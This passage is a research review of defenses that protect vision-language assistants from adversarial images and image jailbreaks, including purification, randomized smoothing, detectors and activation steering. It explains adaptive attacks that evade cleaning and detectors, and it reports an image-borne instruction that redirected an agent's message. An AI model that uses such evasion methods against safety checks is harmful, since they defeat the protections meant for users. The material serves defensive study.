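JPEG compression and color rounding barely help. The median filter, which takes one line of code, did about as well as the trained DISCO network, and the 1.8-point gap between them could easily be chance. Even after the best cleaning, IAU-FOA succeeded nearly as often as M-Attack-v2 did without cleaning, so a few months of progress in attacks canceled most of the benefit. The comparison leaves out how much cleaning worsens the assistants' descriptions of ordinary images.

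Wang and colleagues tested DiffPure, a diffusion purification method, on four open assistants. The last column shows the success rate after DiffPure divided by the rate without cleaning.

| Attack | No cleaning | JPEG | DiffPure | Share surviving DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffVLM | 25.5% | 20.8% | 14.5% | 57% |
| M-Attack | 60.7% | 40.8% | 13.8% | 23% |
| FOA-Attack | 64.5% | 44.7% | 16.9% | 26% |
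| M-Attack-v2 | 77.6% | 58.2% | 34.5% | 44% |
| MPCAttack | 81.8% | 67.8% | 37.9% | 46% |
| PRAF-Attack | 88.6% | 70.1% | 42.7% | 48% |

DiffPure cut every attack's success much more than JPEG did. Wang and colleagues attribute PRAF-Attack's resilience to its use of intermediate layers and its coarse-to-fine target, but the table gives little support for this explanation. MPCAttack works mostly on the final layer, yet it keeps nearly the same share of its success as PRAF-Attack under DiffPure and a slightly larger share under JPEG (83% compared with 79%). AdvDiffVLM loses the least to DiffPure, perhaps because a diffusion model generated its images, leaving little for a second one to remove. It was also exempt from the 16/255 budget.

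### Jailbreak images after cleaning

There is much less evidence on jailbreaks, and it is mixed. Lin and colleagues found that ordinary jailbreak images are fragile even on the model they were made for. On LLaVA-1.5, changing the pixels by a further 0.03 (about 8/255) in the worst direction broke the attack. They also split the image into ten bands, from coarse to fine detail, and removed one band at a time. When the image had been optimized for 750 steps, removing only the third-finest band made the jailbreak fail.

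This suggests that cleaning should work well, since it removes fine detail. But an attacker who expects cleaning could stop after 150 to 250 steps, when the attack already worked and didn't yet depend on the finest bands.

In *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) tried diffusion-based denoising on jailbreak images made with Qi and colleagues' method. They paired five such images with 40 harmful requests and ran up to 350 denoising steps. The images became less similar to the requests in LLaVA's feature space, but many of the requests still got harmful replies. The image may not have caused some of those replies, since LLaVA-1.5 complies with some harmful requests even without an attack, and cleaning the image cannot prevent that.

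### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues introduced for classifiers in 2019, provides a guarantee that cleaning does not. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If that answer is far more common than any other, no small change to the image can alter it.

The reason is that noise blurs the difference between the original image and an altered one. When two images are close together, their noisy copies largely overlap, so the share of copies that get each answer can't differ much. With two possible answers, the certified radius is

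R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 99% becomes 2.33. The radius is a Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value.

With noise of 0.25 and 99% agreement, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. An attack of length 0.25 could lower the agreement to 91% at worst, and an attack would have to be longer than 0.58 to lower it below half.

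That is a very small distance for an image. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each of them by 16/255 gives a total length of

(16/255) · √150,528 ≈ 24

This is about 42 times the certified radius of 0.58. A change of length 0.58 could be spread evenly, moving each pixel value by less than half a step on the 0-to-255 scale, or it could move about 85 of the values by the full 16 steps. Certifying a radius of 24 at the same level of agreement would take noise of about 10, while pixel values run only from 0 to 1.

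The defender also has to estimate p from a limited number of copies and use a cautious lower bound. If all of 100 copies agree, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 93.3%, which certifies a radius of 0.38. With 10,000 copies in full agreement, the radius rises to 0.80, but each copy requires another run of the model.

### What a certificate means for free text

An assistant rarely writes exactly the same reply twice, so the defender can't rely on counting identical replies. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) add a judge model that sorts replies into classes. The judge can label replies as harmful or harmless, match them to a robot's fixed list of actions, or group those that mean the same thing.

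When the classes are harmful and harmless, the certificate covers one image paired with one request. It guarantees that no image within the radius would make most replies harmful, but some replies may still be harmful. The guarantee applies to the vote over many noisy copies, not to the original assistant. A user attempting a jailbreak can also choose a starting image that no certificate covers.

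Seferis and colleagues prove that the certificate remains valid if the judge is wrong less than half the time, assuming that it mislabels harmful and harmless replies equally often. But if 60% of the replies are harmful, and the judge misses 30% of those but makes no other errors, it labels 58% of all replies harmless. The system then certifies an image that mostly produces harmful replies.

Seferis and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.6 on Qi and colleagues' harmful requests, with noise of 0.5 and Gemma 2 as the judge. Using 100 copies instead of 10,000 halved the average radius and lowered the share of requests they could certify by about 15%. On four A100 GPUs, certification took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and 38 seconds with 1,000, while an ordinary reply took about 1.6 seconds. They could not certify at least one request because most of the replies to it were harmful.

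They describe this as a provable defense against recent jailbreak attacks, but the certified radius is too small to support that claim. At these settings it can't exceed about 1.6 even if all 10,000 copies agree, while an attack with a 16/255 budget can have a length of 24. Smoothing may still stop such an attack in practice, but without a guarantee.

Another option is to certify a safety filter, a separate model that only labels inputs as safe or unsafe. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, did this for attackers who alter the image and also add words to the text. They derived a joint certificate because separate ones for the image and the text wouldn't cover cases where two changes that are harmless alone flip the filter's decision together. They tested it on memes whose image and text each look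 safe alone but are unsafe together.

The filter stayed certified up to an average image radius of 3.99 with the text unchanged, and 3.76 if the attacker also added one text token. These averages cover only the 100 examples that at least one of the methods could certify. At a radius of 0.5 with three added tokens, about 36% to 38% of examples remained certified.

The radii are large partly because the filter blocks an input if even 1 noisy copy in about 22,000 looks unsafe. With noise of 1.0, an input that looks unsafe in half its copies gets a radius of 3.9 under this rule and 0 under a majority vote. But this rule also makes it easy to block harmless inputs. The joint certificate also takes about 500 seconds per input on an H100 processor, far too long for a chat.

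### Masking random pixels

SmoothVLM needs less computation because it has a weaker guarantee. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a defense against adversarial patches, which are small areas of an image that the attacker can change without limit. SmoothVLM makes up to ten copies of the image, blanks out random pixels in each, gets a reply for each copy, and returns one from the majority group.

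The vote makes a moderately reliable defense much more reliable. If each masked copy has an 80% chance of defeating the attack, then at least five of ten copies do so 99.4% of the time. But this result depends on each copy's chance of success, and Sun and colleagues assume, based on measurements of existing patches, that masking enough of the patch usually breaks the attack. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee needs no such assumption about the attack.

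Sun and colleagues made 300 successful patches using versions of the feature-level attack by Shayegani and colleagues and the output-level attack by Qi and colleagues. With ten copies, SmoothVLM reduced the patches' success rate on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 from 100% to at most 5%. The replies recovered the meaning of the original image 67.3% to 95.0% of the time. These results cover only two assistants, both weakly guarded.

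### Detecting adversarial images

Detectors also exploit the fragility of attacks. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes eight altered copies of an input, mainly by rotating, blurring or reducing colors, and compares the assistant's replies. If an attack works on some copies and fails on others, the replies will differ sharply, and JailGuard raises an alarm. It also raises one if every reply is a refusal.

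To compare replies, JailGuard turns each into a vector and computes the cosine similarity of every pair. It rescales each reply's list of similarities to add up to 1 and measures how much the lists differ. With only two replies, a similarity of 0.9 gives a difference of 0.006, and a similarity of 0.2 gives 1.07. The alarm threshold for images is a difference of 0.025, which corresponds to a similarity of about 0.8 between two replies.

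The image tests used 200 adversarial images, 200 images containing harmful text, and 600 ordinary inputs. Averaged over the different ways of altering images, JailGuard caught 77.9% of the attacks and classified 79.5% of all inputs correctly. These figures imply false alarms on about 19% of ordinary inputs. The rate may be higher on new inputs, because the researchers chose the threshold using 70% of the same data. Each check requires eight replies from the assistant.

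CIDER, a detector by Xu and colleagues, measures how similar an image's features are to those of the user's request, before and after denoising the image. It doesn't use the assistant's replies. In their tests, denoising made jailbreak images noticeably less similar to the harmful request but changed the similarity less for ordinary photos, so CIDER flags an image if the similarity drops too far.

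Xu and colleagues set CIDER's threshold so that 95% of clean images would pass, and CIDER detected 79.7% of 800 jailbreak attempts. The clean images used to set the threshold were paired with harmful requests, so the 5% false-alarm rate may not hold for ordinary questions. CIDER runs up to 350 denoising steps per image.

On the same attempts, JailGuard's detection rate ranged from 32.3% with InstructBLIP to 94.0% with GPT-4V. JailGuard counts a unanimous refusal as a detection, so the 94.0% probably reflects GPT-4V's refusals more than any ability to detect adversarial images.

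A 5% false-alarm rate is high for a public service. If 10 of every 10,000 uploaded images are adversarial, a detector that catches 80% of them finds 8 and wrongly flags about 500 ordinary images. At a 19% false-alarm rate, it would wrongly flag about 1,900.

### Attackers who know the defense

Many defenses for image classifiers did well against existing attacks but failed once attackers took the defenses into account. Seferis and colleagues, citing a 2018 study by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, write that most defenses without a guarantee have been broken. Researchers therefore need to test a defense with adaptive attacks.

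Attackers have a standard answer to each kind of defense. If a cleaning step has no useful gradient, as with color rounding, they substitute a smooth approximation while optimizing the image. For a detector, they add its alarm score to the loss. Against random noise or masks, they minimize the average loss over many random versions t of the defense:

minimize average over t of L(t(x′))

This favors pixel changes that help under most versions.

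Neither cleaning comparison meets this standard, because the researchers made the images first and cleaned them afterward. The success rates after cleaning are therefore best read as a minimum for an informed attacker, who could include the median filter or DiffPure in the optimization. Both results concern misperception, but the denoising test by Xu and colleagues has the same weakness for jailbreaks.

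The detection rates for images also come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the detectors. CIDER might miss a jailbreak image optimized with a penalty for the drop in similarity. JailGuard might miss one that works on all eight copies, since the replies would then agree. Cui and colleagues already optimize their jailbreak image under random rotations, one of the alterations JailGuard applies.

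Sun and colleagues tested SmoothVLM against an adaptive attack that optimizes patches over random masks. The patches almost never worked, and the loss stayed above the level that a successful attack needs, even after 8,000 steps and about 50 minutes on one A100. They argue that averaging over masks makes the optimization require at least ten times as much computation. This suggests that a determined attacker would need more time, but might still succeed. They also acknowledge that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to perturbations spread over the whole image, the kind that most attacks on assistants use.

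The tests of robust encoders by Schlarmann et al. and Malik et al. included direct attacks on the defended assistant, which tried to make it describe images wrongly or give harmful replies.

Delattre and colleagues attacked their smoothed filter by directly raising the probability that it would label noisy copies as safe. That probability averaged about 74% within the certified limits and reached 90% with four extra tokens. An unsafe input gets past the filter only if the probability exceeds 99.995%, which the attack never reached. A majority-vote filter would have let these inputs through, so the protection came from the very strict threshold. The test used only 20 examples and 20 steps per attack.

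## Safeguards in the language model and around it

Robust encoders and image cleaning help an assistant describe an altered picture correctly. They don't help when an unaltered picture has harmful content, such as a clear photo of a harmful request in large print, or when the assistant understands the picture and the request and complies anyway. In both cases, protection has to come from the language model or from checks around it.

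Adding a blank image to harmful text requests raised the jailbreak rate of LLaVA-1.5 by about 28 percentage points, according to *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026).

### Recognizing harm but not refusing

Some researchers think that images stop a model from recognizing harmful requests. Much of their evidence comes from requests with vague text, where only the image shows the harmful part, so it's hard to tell whether the image or the vague wording caused the jailbreak. Wei and colleagues instead kept the harmful request in the text and added an image.

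Wei and colleagues compared harmless inputs, harmful inputs that the model refused, and harmful inputs that it answered. In LLaVA-1.5 and two other open assistants, the three groups had clearly different representations in the middle and later layers. They conclude that the models detect the harm but fail to refuse. They also note that many of the harmful answers contain safety warnings.

Neither observation is conclusive. The harmless inputs came from a different dataset, so part of the separation may reflect that dataset's style. The phrases counted as safety warnings include "please note that" and "it's important to note", which assistants use in all kinds of answers.

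### Removing the shift toward compliance

Wei and colleagues also built a defense, JRS-Rem, which edits the model's activations just before it starts to reply. For each layer, they averaged the representations of 50 refused inputs and of 50 successful jailbreaks. The direction d, a vector of length 1, points from the first average to the second. The image's push toward compliance is then

s = (h(image and text) − h(text alone)) · d

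where h is the layer's representation of the last input token. If s is more than 0.2 times the length of the whole shift, the defense subtracts s · d from the representation.

Suppose d is (1, 0), the text alone gives (1, 2), and adding an image gives (4, 6). The shift is (3, 4), with length 5, and s is 3. The ratio is 0.6, so the defense subtracts (3, 0) and leaves (1, 6). This returns the first number to its text-only value and keeps the image's effect on the second. If another image shifts the representation by (0.4, 5), the ratio is only 0.08, so the defense subtracts nothing.

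The next table compares JRS-Rem on LLaVA-1.5 with two simpler defenses. AdaShield adds a safety instruction to the prompt, and ECSO replaces the image with a caption. The jailbreak images, from HADES, combine harmful pictures with printed keywords. Each request got one try, and a reply counted as a jailbreak if at least two of three judges (a keyword list and two safety classifiers) labeled it harmful.

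| Defense | Jailbreak success | Science questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 64.0% |
| AdaShield | 29.0% | 39.5% |
| ECSO | 31.6% | 57.8% |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4% | 64.0% |

Removing an equally large component in a random direction left the jailbreak rate at 84.2%. In the reverse experiment, pushing refused requests along d turned 68% to 80% of them into jailbreaks, while pushing them in a random direction did so for at most 1.6%. These tests are good evidence that d affects refusal, whether or not the model recognizes the harm.

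The tests of JRS-Rem on optimized images are weak evidence that it stops such attacks, because the optimization seems to have added nothing even without the defense. JRS-Rem cut the success of HADES images with a gradient-optimized part from 76.1% to 11.3% on LLaVA, but without the defense, the images lacking that part had succeeded 84.9% of the time. Wei and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which they optimized a patch covering the top quarter of each image with full knowledge of the defense, and success reached at most 14%. Without the defense, an ordinary version of the patch succeeded on 79% of the 100 test images, which was no better than images with no patch.

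Newer models also need this defense less. On the same HADES requests, the undefended jailbreak rate was 14.9% for Qwen2-VL, 11.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and 2.4% for Qwen3-VL. JRS-Rem lowered Qwen3-VL's rate to 0.9% but also lowered its score on the science questions by 1.5 points. Better safety training probably explains much of the decline in jailbreak rates from Qwen2-VL to Qwen3-VL, although the newer models' training data may also include material similar to this 2024 dataset.

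### Harmless images cause a similar shift

A later audit found that jailbreak images and harmless images move a model in similar directions, which complicates the idea that jailbreak images have a direction of their own. In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) measured the average shift from adding an image to a harmful request, once with harmless images and once with jailbreak images. In the middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two shifts had a cosine of 0.949. Across five models and three layers of each, the cosine never fell below 0.75.

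The two studies are compatible because they measured different directions. Wei and colleagues subtracted refused inputs from jailbroken ones. Both kinds included images, which cancels much of the effect of having an image. Yin and colleagues measured that effect. They also paired harmless images with harmful requests, whereas Wei and colleagues paired them with harmless questions and found almost no shift along d.

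Yin and colleagues conclude that jailbreak images and harmless ones shift the model's activations in the same direction, but by different amounts. Their data only partly support this. In the middle layer of LLaVA, position along the shared direction ranked a jailbreak image above a harmless one 68% of the time (chance is 50%). A classifier with access to all the activations did so 94% of the time, and removing the shared direction beforehand barely changed that result. Most of the usable difference must therefore lie outside the shared direction, though some of it may reflect the visual style of the attack images rather than their effect on refusal.

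The size of the shift would therefore be a poor way to detect jailbreak images. If the positions of jailbreak and harmless images followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 80% of the jailbreak images would also flag about 57% of the harmless ones.

A defense that corrects the activations can tolerate such errors better than one that blocks the image. When Yin and colleagues subtracted the average image shift from every input, accuracy on English multiple-choice questions about pictures fell by at most 2.6 points. But neither study measured how often a defended model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, where false alarms would bother users most.

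The best correction also differs between models. The table shows how often each model refused requests with jailbreak images when Yin and colleagues applied the corrections at a late layer. "Subtract difference" means subtracting only the difference between the jailbreak shift and the harmless shift.

| Model | No defense | Subtract image shift | Subtract difference | Instruction to ignore the image |
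|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.5% | 52.3% | 70.8% | 16.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 21.5% | 36.9% | 76.9% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 20.8% | 43.8% | 89.6% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.3% | 64.6% | 50.8% | 70.8% |
| Pixtral-12B | 21.3% | 74.5% | 53.2% | 17.0% |

On the first three models, the small difference between the two shifts was more useful than the large part they share. On Qwen2.5-VL, adding a sentence to the prompt worked best. The model answered questions about pictures almost as accurately as before, so it evidently still used the pictures.

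A developer can't copy a direction from one model to another. LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B have vectors with the same number of entries, but their image-shift directions were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of at most 0.04. In one test on 20 requests, Pixtral's own direction raised its refusal rate from 15% to 75%, but with LLaVA's direction the rate was 10%. This agrees with Gupta and colleagues' theorem that a fixed change to the activations rarely transfers. Recomputing the direction for a new model takes minutes, but it requires access to the model's internals.

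Yin and colleagues measured all these refusal rates by checking the start of each reply against a list of refusal phrases. When a language model classified the replies instead, it counted 81% to 95% as refusals before any defense, and the average gain from subtracting the image shift fell from 41 points to 8. Subtracting the shift still increased refusals on average, but how much harm it prevented is uncertain. The audit also included no adaptive attacks.

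### Training the language model to refuse

Developers can also change the model itself through multimodal refusal training, which adds harmful requests with images to the safety-tuning data and trains the model to refuse them. The model may still answer when an attack makes the input look unlike anything in the training data.

Circuit breakers target the harmful reply instead of the many inputs that could lead to it. The method, from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), starts with a frozen copy of the model. Training makes the new model's internal vectors perpendicular to the frozen copy's on harmful examples, which disrupts the reply, and keeps them close to the copy's on ordinary examples. FARE also uses a frozen copy, but only to keep the vectors close.

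"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" applied the method to a version of LLaVA, adding synthetic image-and-text examples to the training data. The model was then attacked with 133 harmful requests and images optimized with full access to its internals, and the replies were checked by hand. The model complied much less often and kept its general abilities. This test is more relevant to image jailbreaks than most refusal tests because the attacker optimized the pixels.

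Rando and colleagues found with Chameleon that circuit breakers trained only on text can also protect against adversarial images. The version of their attack that bypasses the model's rounding step was better at getting around this protection. However, images made that way stopped working on the ordinary model once rounding was restored, so they may not threaten a deployed model.

### Longer reasoning

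Some models can use more computation to reason before they answer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether this makes attacks less effective. In the image test, a version of o1 had to choose the correct label for adversarial images made to attack Bard in 2023, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and for the same images without the attack.

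Accuracy on the adversarial images rose as o1 reasoned longer, but it also rose on the clean images, so part of the gain is ordinary improvement at the task. The experiment measured misperception, not jailbreaks, and nobody had optimized the images against o1. The Bard attack later failed completely on six recent closed models, so it is a weak test by current standards.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) suggests why reasoning might not be enough. In one experiment, LLaVA-1.5 described the attacked images and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose labels from the descriptions. Giving Claude up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning didn't help, presumably because the descriptions had already lost the information it needed. The later FRA-Attack tests on GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini also found almost no benefit from extended reasoning.

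The evidence on jailbreaks in OpenAI's study comes from text. Zaremba and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped most when the rule was unambiguous. It made little difference when an attacker could reword a harmful request until answering it no longer clearly broke a policy.

### Filters and limits on actions

Safety filters can check a model's outputs as well as its inputs. OpenAI combines trained refusals with such filters, including some that use a model's internal activations to detect cyberattacks. For its image generator, OpenAI checks every text and image input, then checks the finished picture before showing it to the user.

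An input filter can catch a harmful picture that hasn't been altered, whereas image cleaning would leave it intact. But if the filter has its own vision encoder, an adversarial image may fool it too. Nie and colleagues' misperception attack got unsafe images past content moderation.

An output filter that checks only the assistant's text is harder to attack with an image because it never processes the image. To get past it, the attacker must make the assistant write a harmful reply that the filter classifies as safe. Such a filter is useful against image jailbreaks, especially universal images that aren't designed to disguise the reply.

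Developers can also restrict what an agent may do with information from an image. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) describes an agent that had to send a message after reading an attached image. Text in the image named a destination chosen by the attacker, and the agent sent the message there in all five runs. After the researchers hardened the system, the agent still read the image and sent a message in all five runs, but never to the attacker's destination. Five runs are too few to establish a reliable success rate, but they show that a system can use an image without letting the image determine where data goes.

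### What developers test

The 2026 system cards report tests with harmful images and hidden instructions, which differ from tests with optimized pixels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests with disallowed requests that combine text and images. Astra generally gave safer replies than GPT-5.6 Sol, though it did slightly worse on hate, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

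The card's jailbreak tests use prompts written by attacker models and conversations in which the attacker adapts to Astra's answers. These tests run without the production filters, so they measure only the model's own resistance. Optimized images do not appear in the card's descriptions of these tests or of the image tests.

Instructions hidden in third-party content get more attention. The testing company Gray Swan tried 1,810 such attacks on agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra with its safeguards on and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The results don't separate instructions in images from instructions in text. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for these attacks.

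These results are encouraging for instructions that a model can read in an image, but they don't show how the models would respond to images like those made by IAU-FOA or UltraBreak.

### Harmful answers and false answers

Most safeguards in this group respond to harmful content, so they offer little protection against misperception. If an adversarial image makes an assistant describe a dog as a cat, or a doctored product photo makes it recommend the wrong item, the reply contains nothing harmful for a text-only output filter to block. Refusal training and circuit breakers don't apply either, because the request and the answer are both harmless in themselves. JRS-Rem is designed to preserve the visual information it treats as unrelated to refusal, including any false information.

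ECSO replaces the image with a caption, which may restore a refusal, but if the attack makes the encoder misread the image, the caption will be wrong too. A filter would need an independent way to check the image, such as a second model with a different encoder. Even that might not work, because the strongest misperception attacks optimize against several encoders at once.

For an agent, limiting the damage may be easier than detecting the false description. OpenAI trains Astra to ask for the user's approval before certain purchases and messages. If an altered photo has led the agent to choose the wrong product, the user can still notice the mistake before paying. An assistant that only describes pictures has no such approval step, and a user who can't see the picture can't easily tell that the description is wrong.
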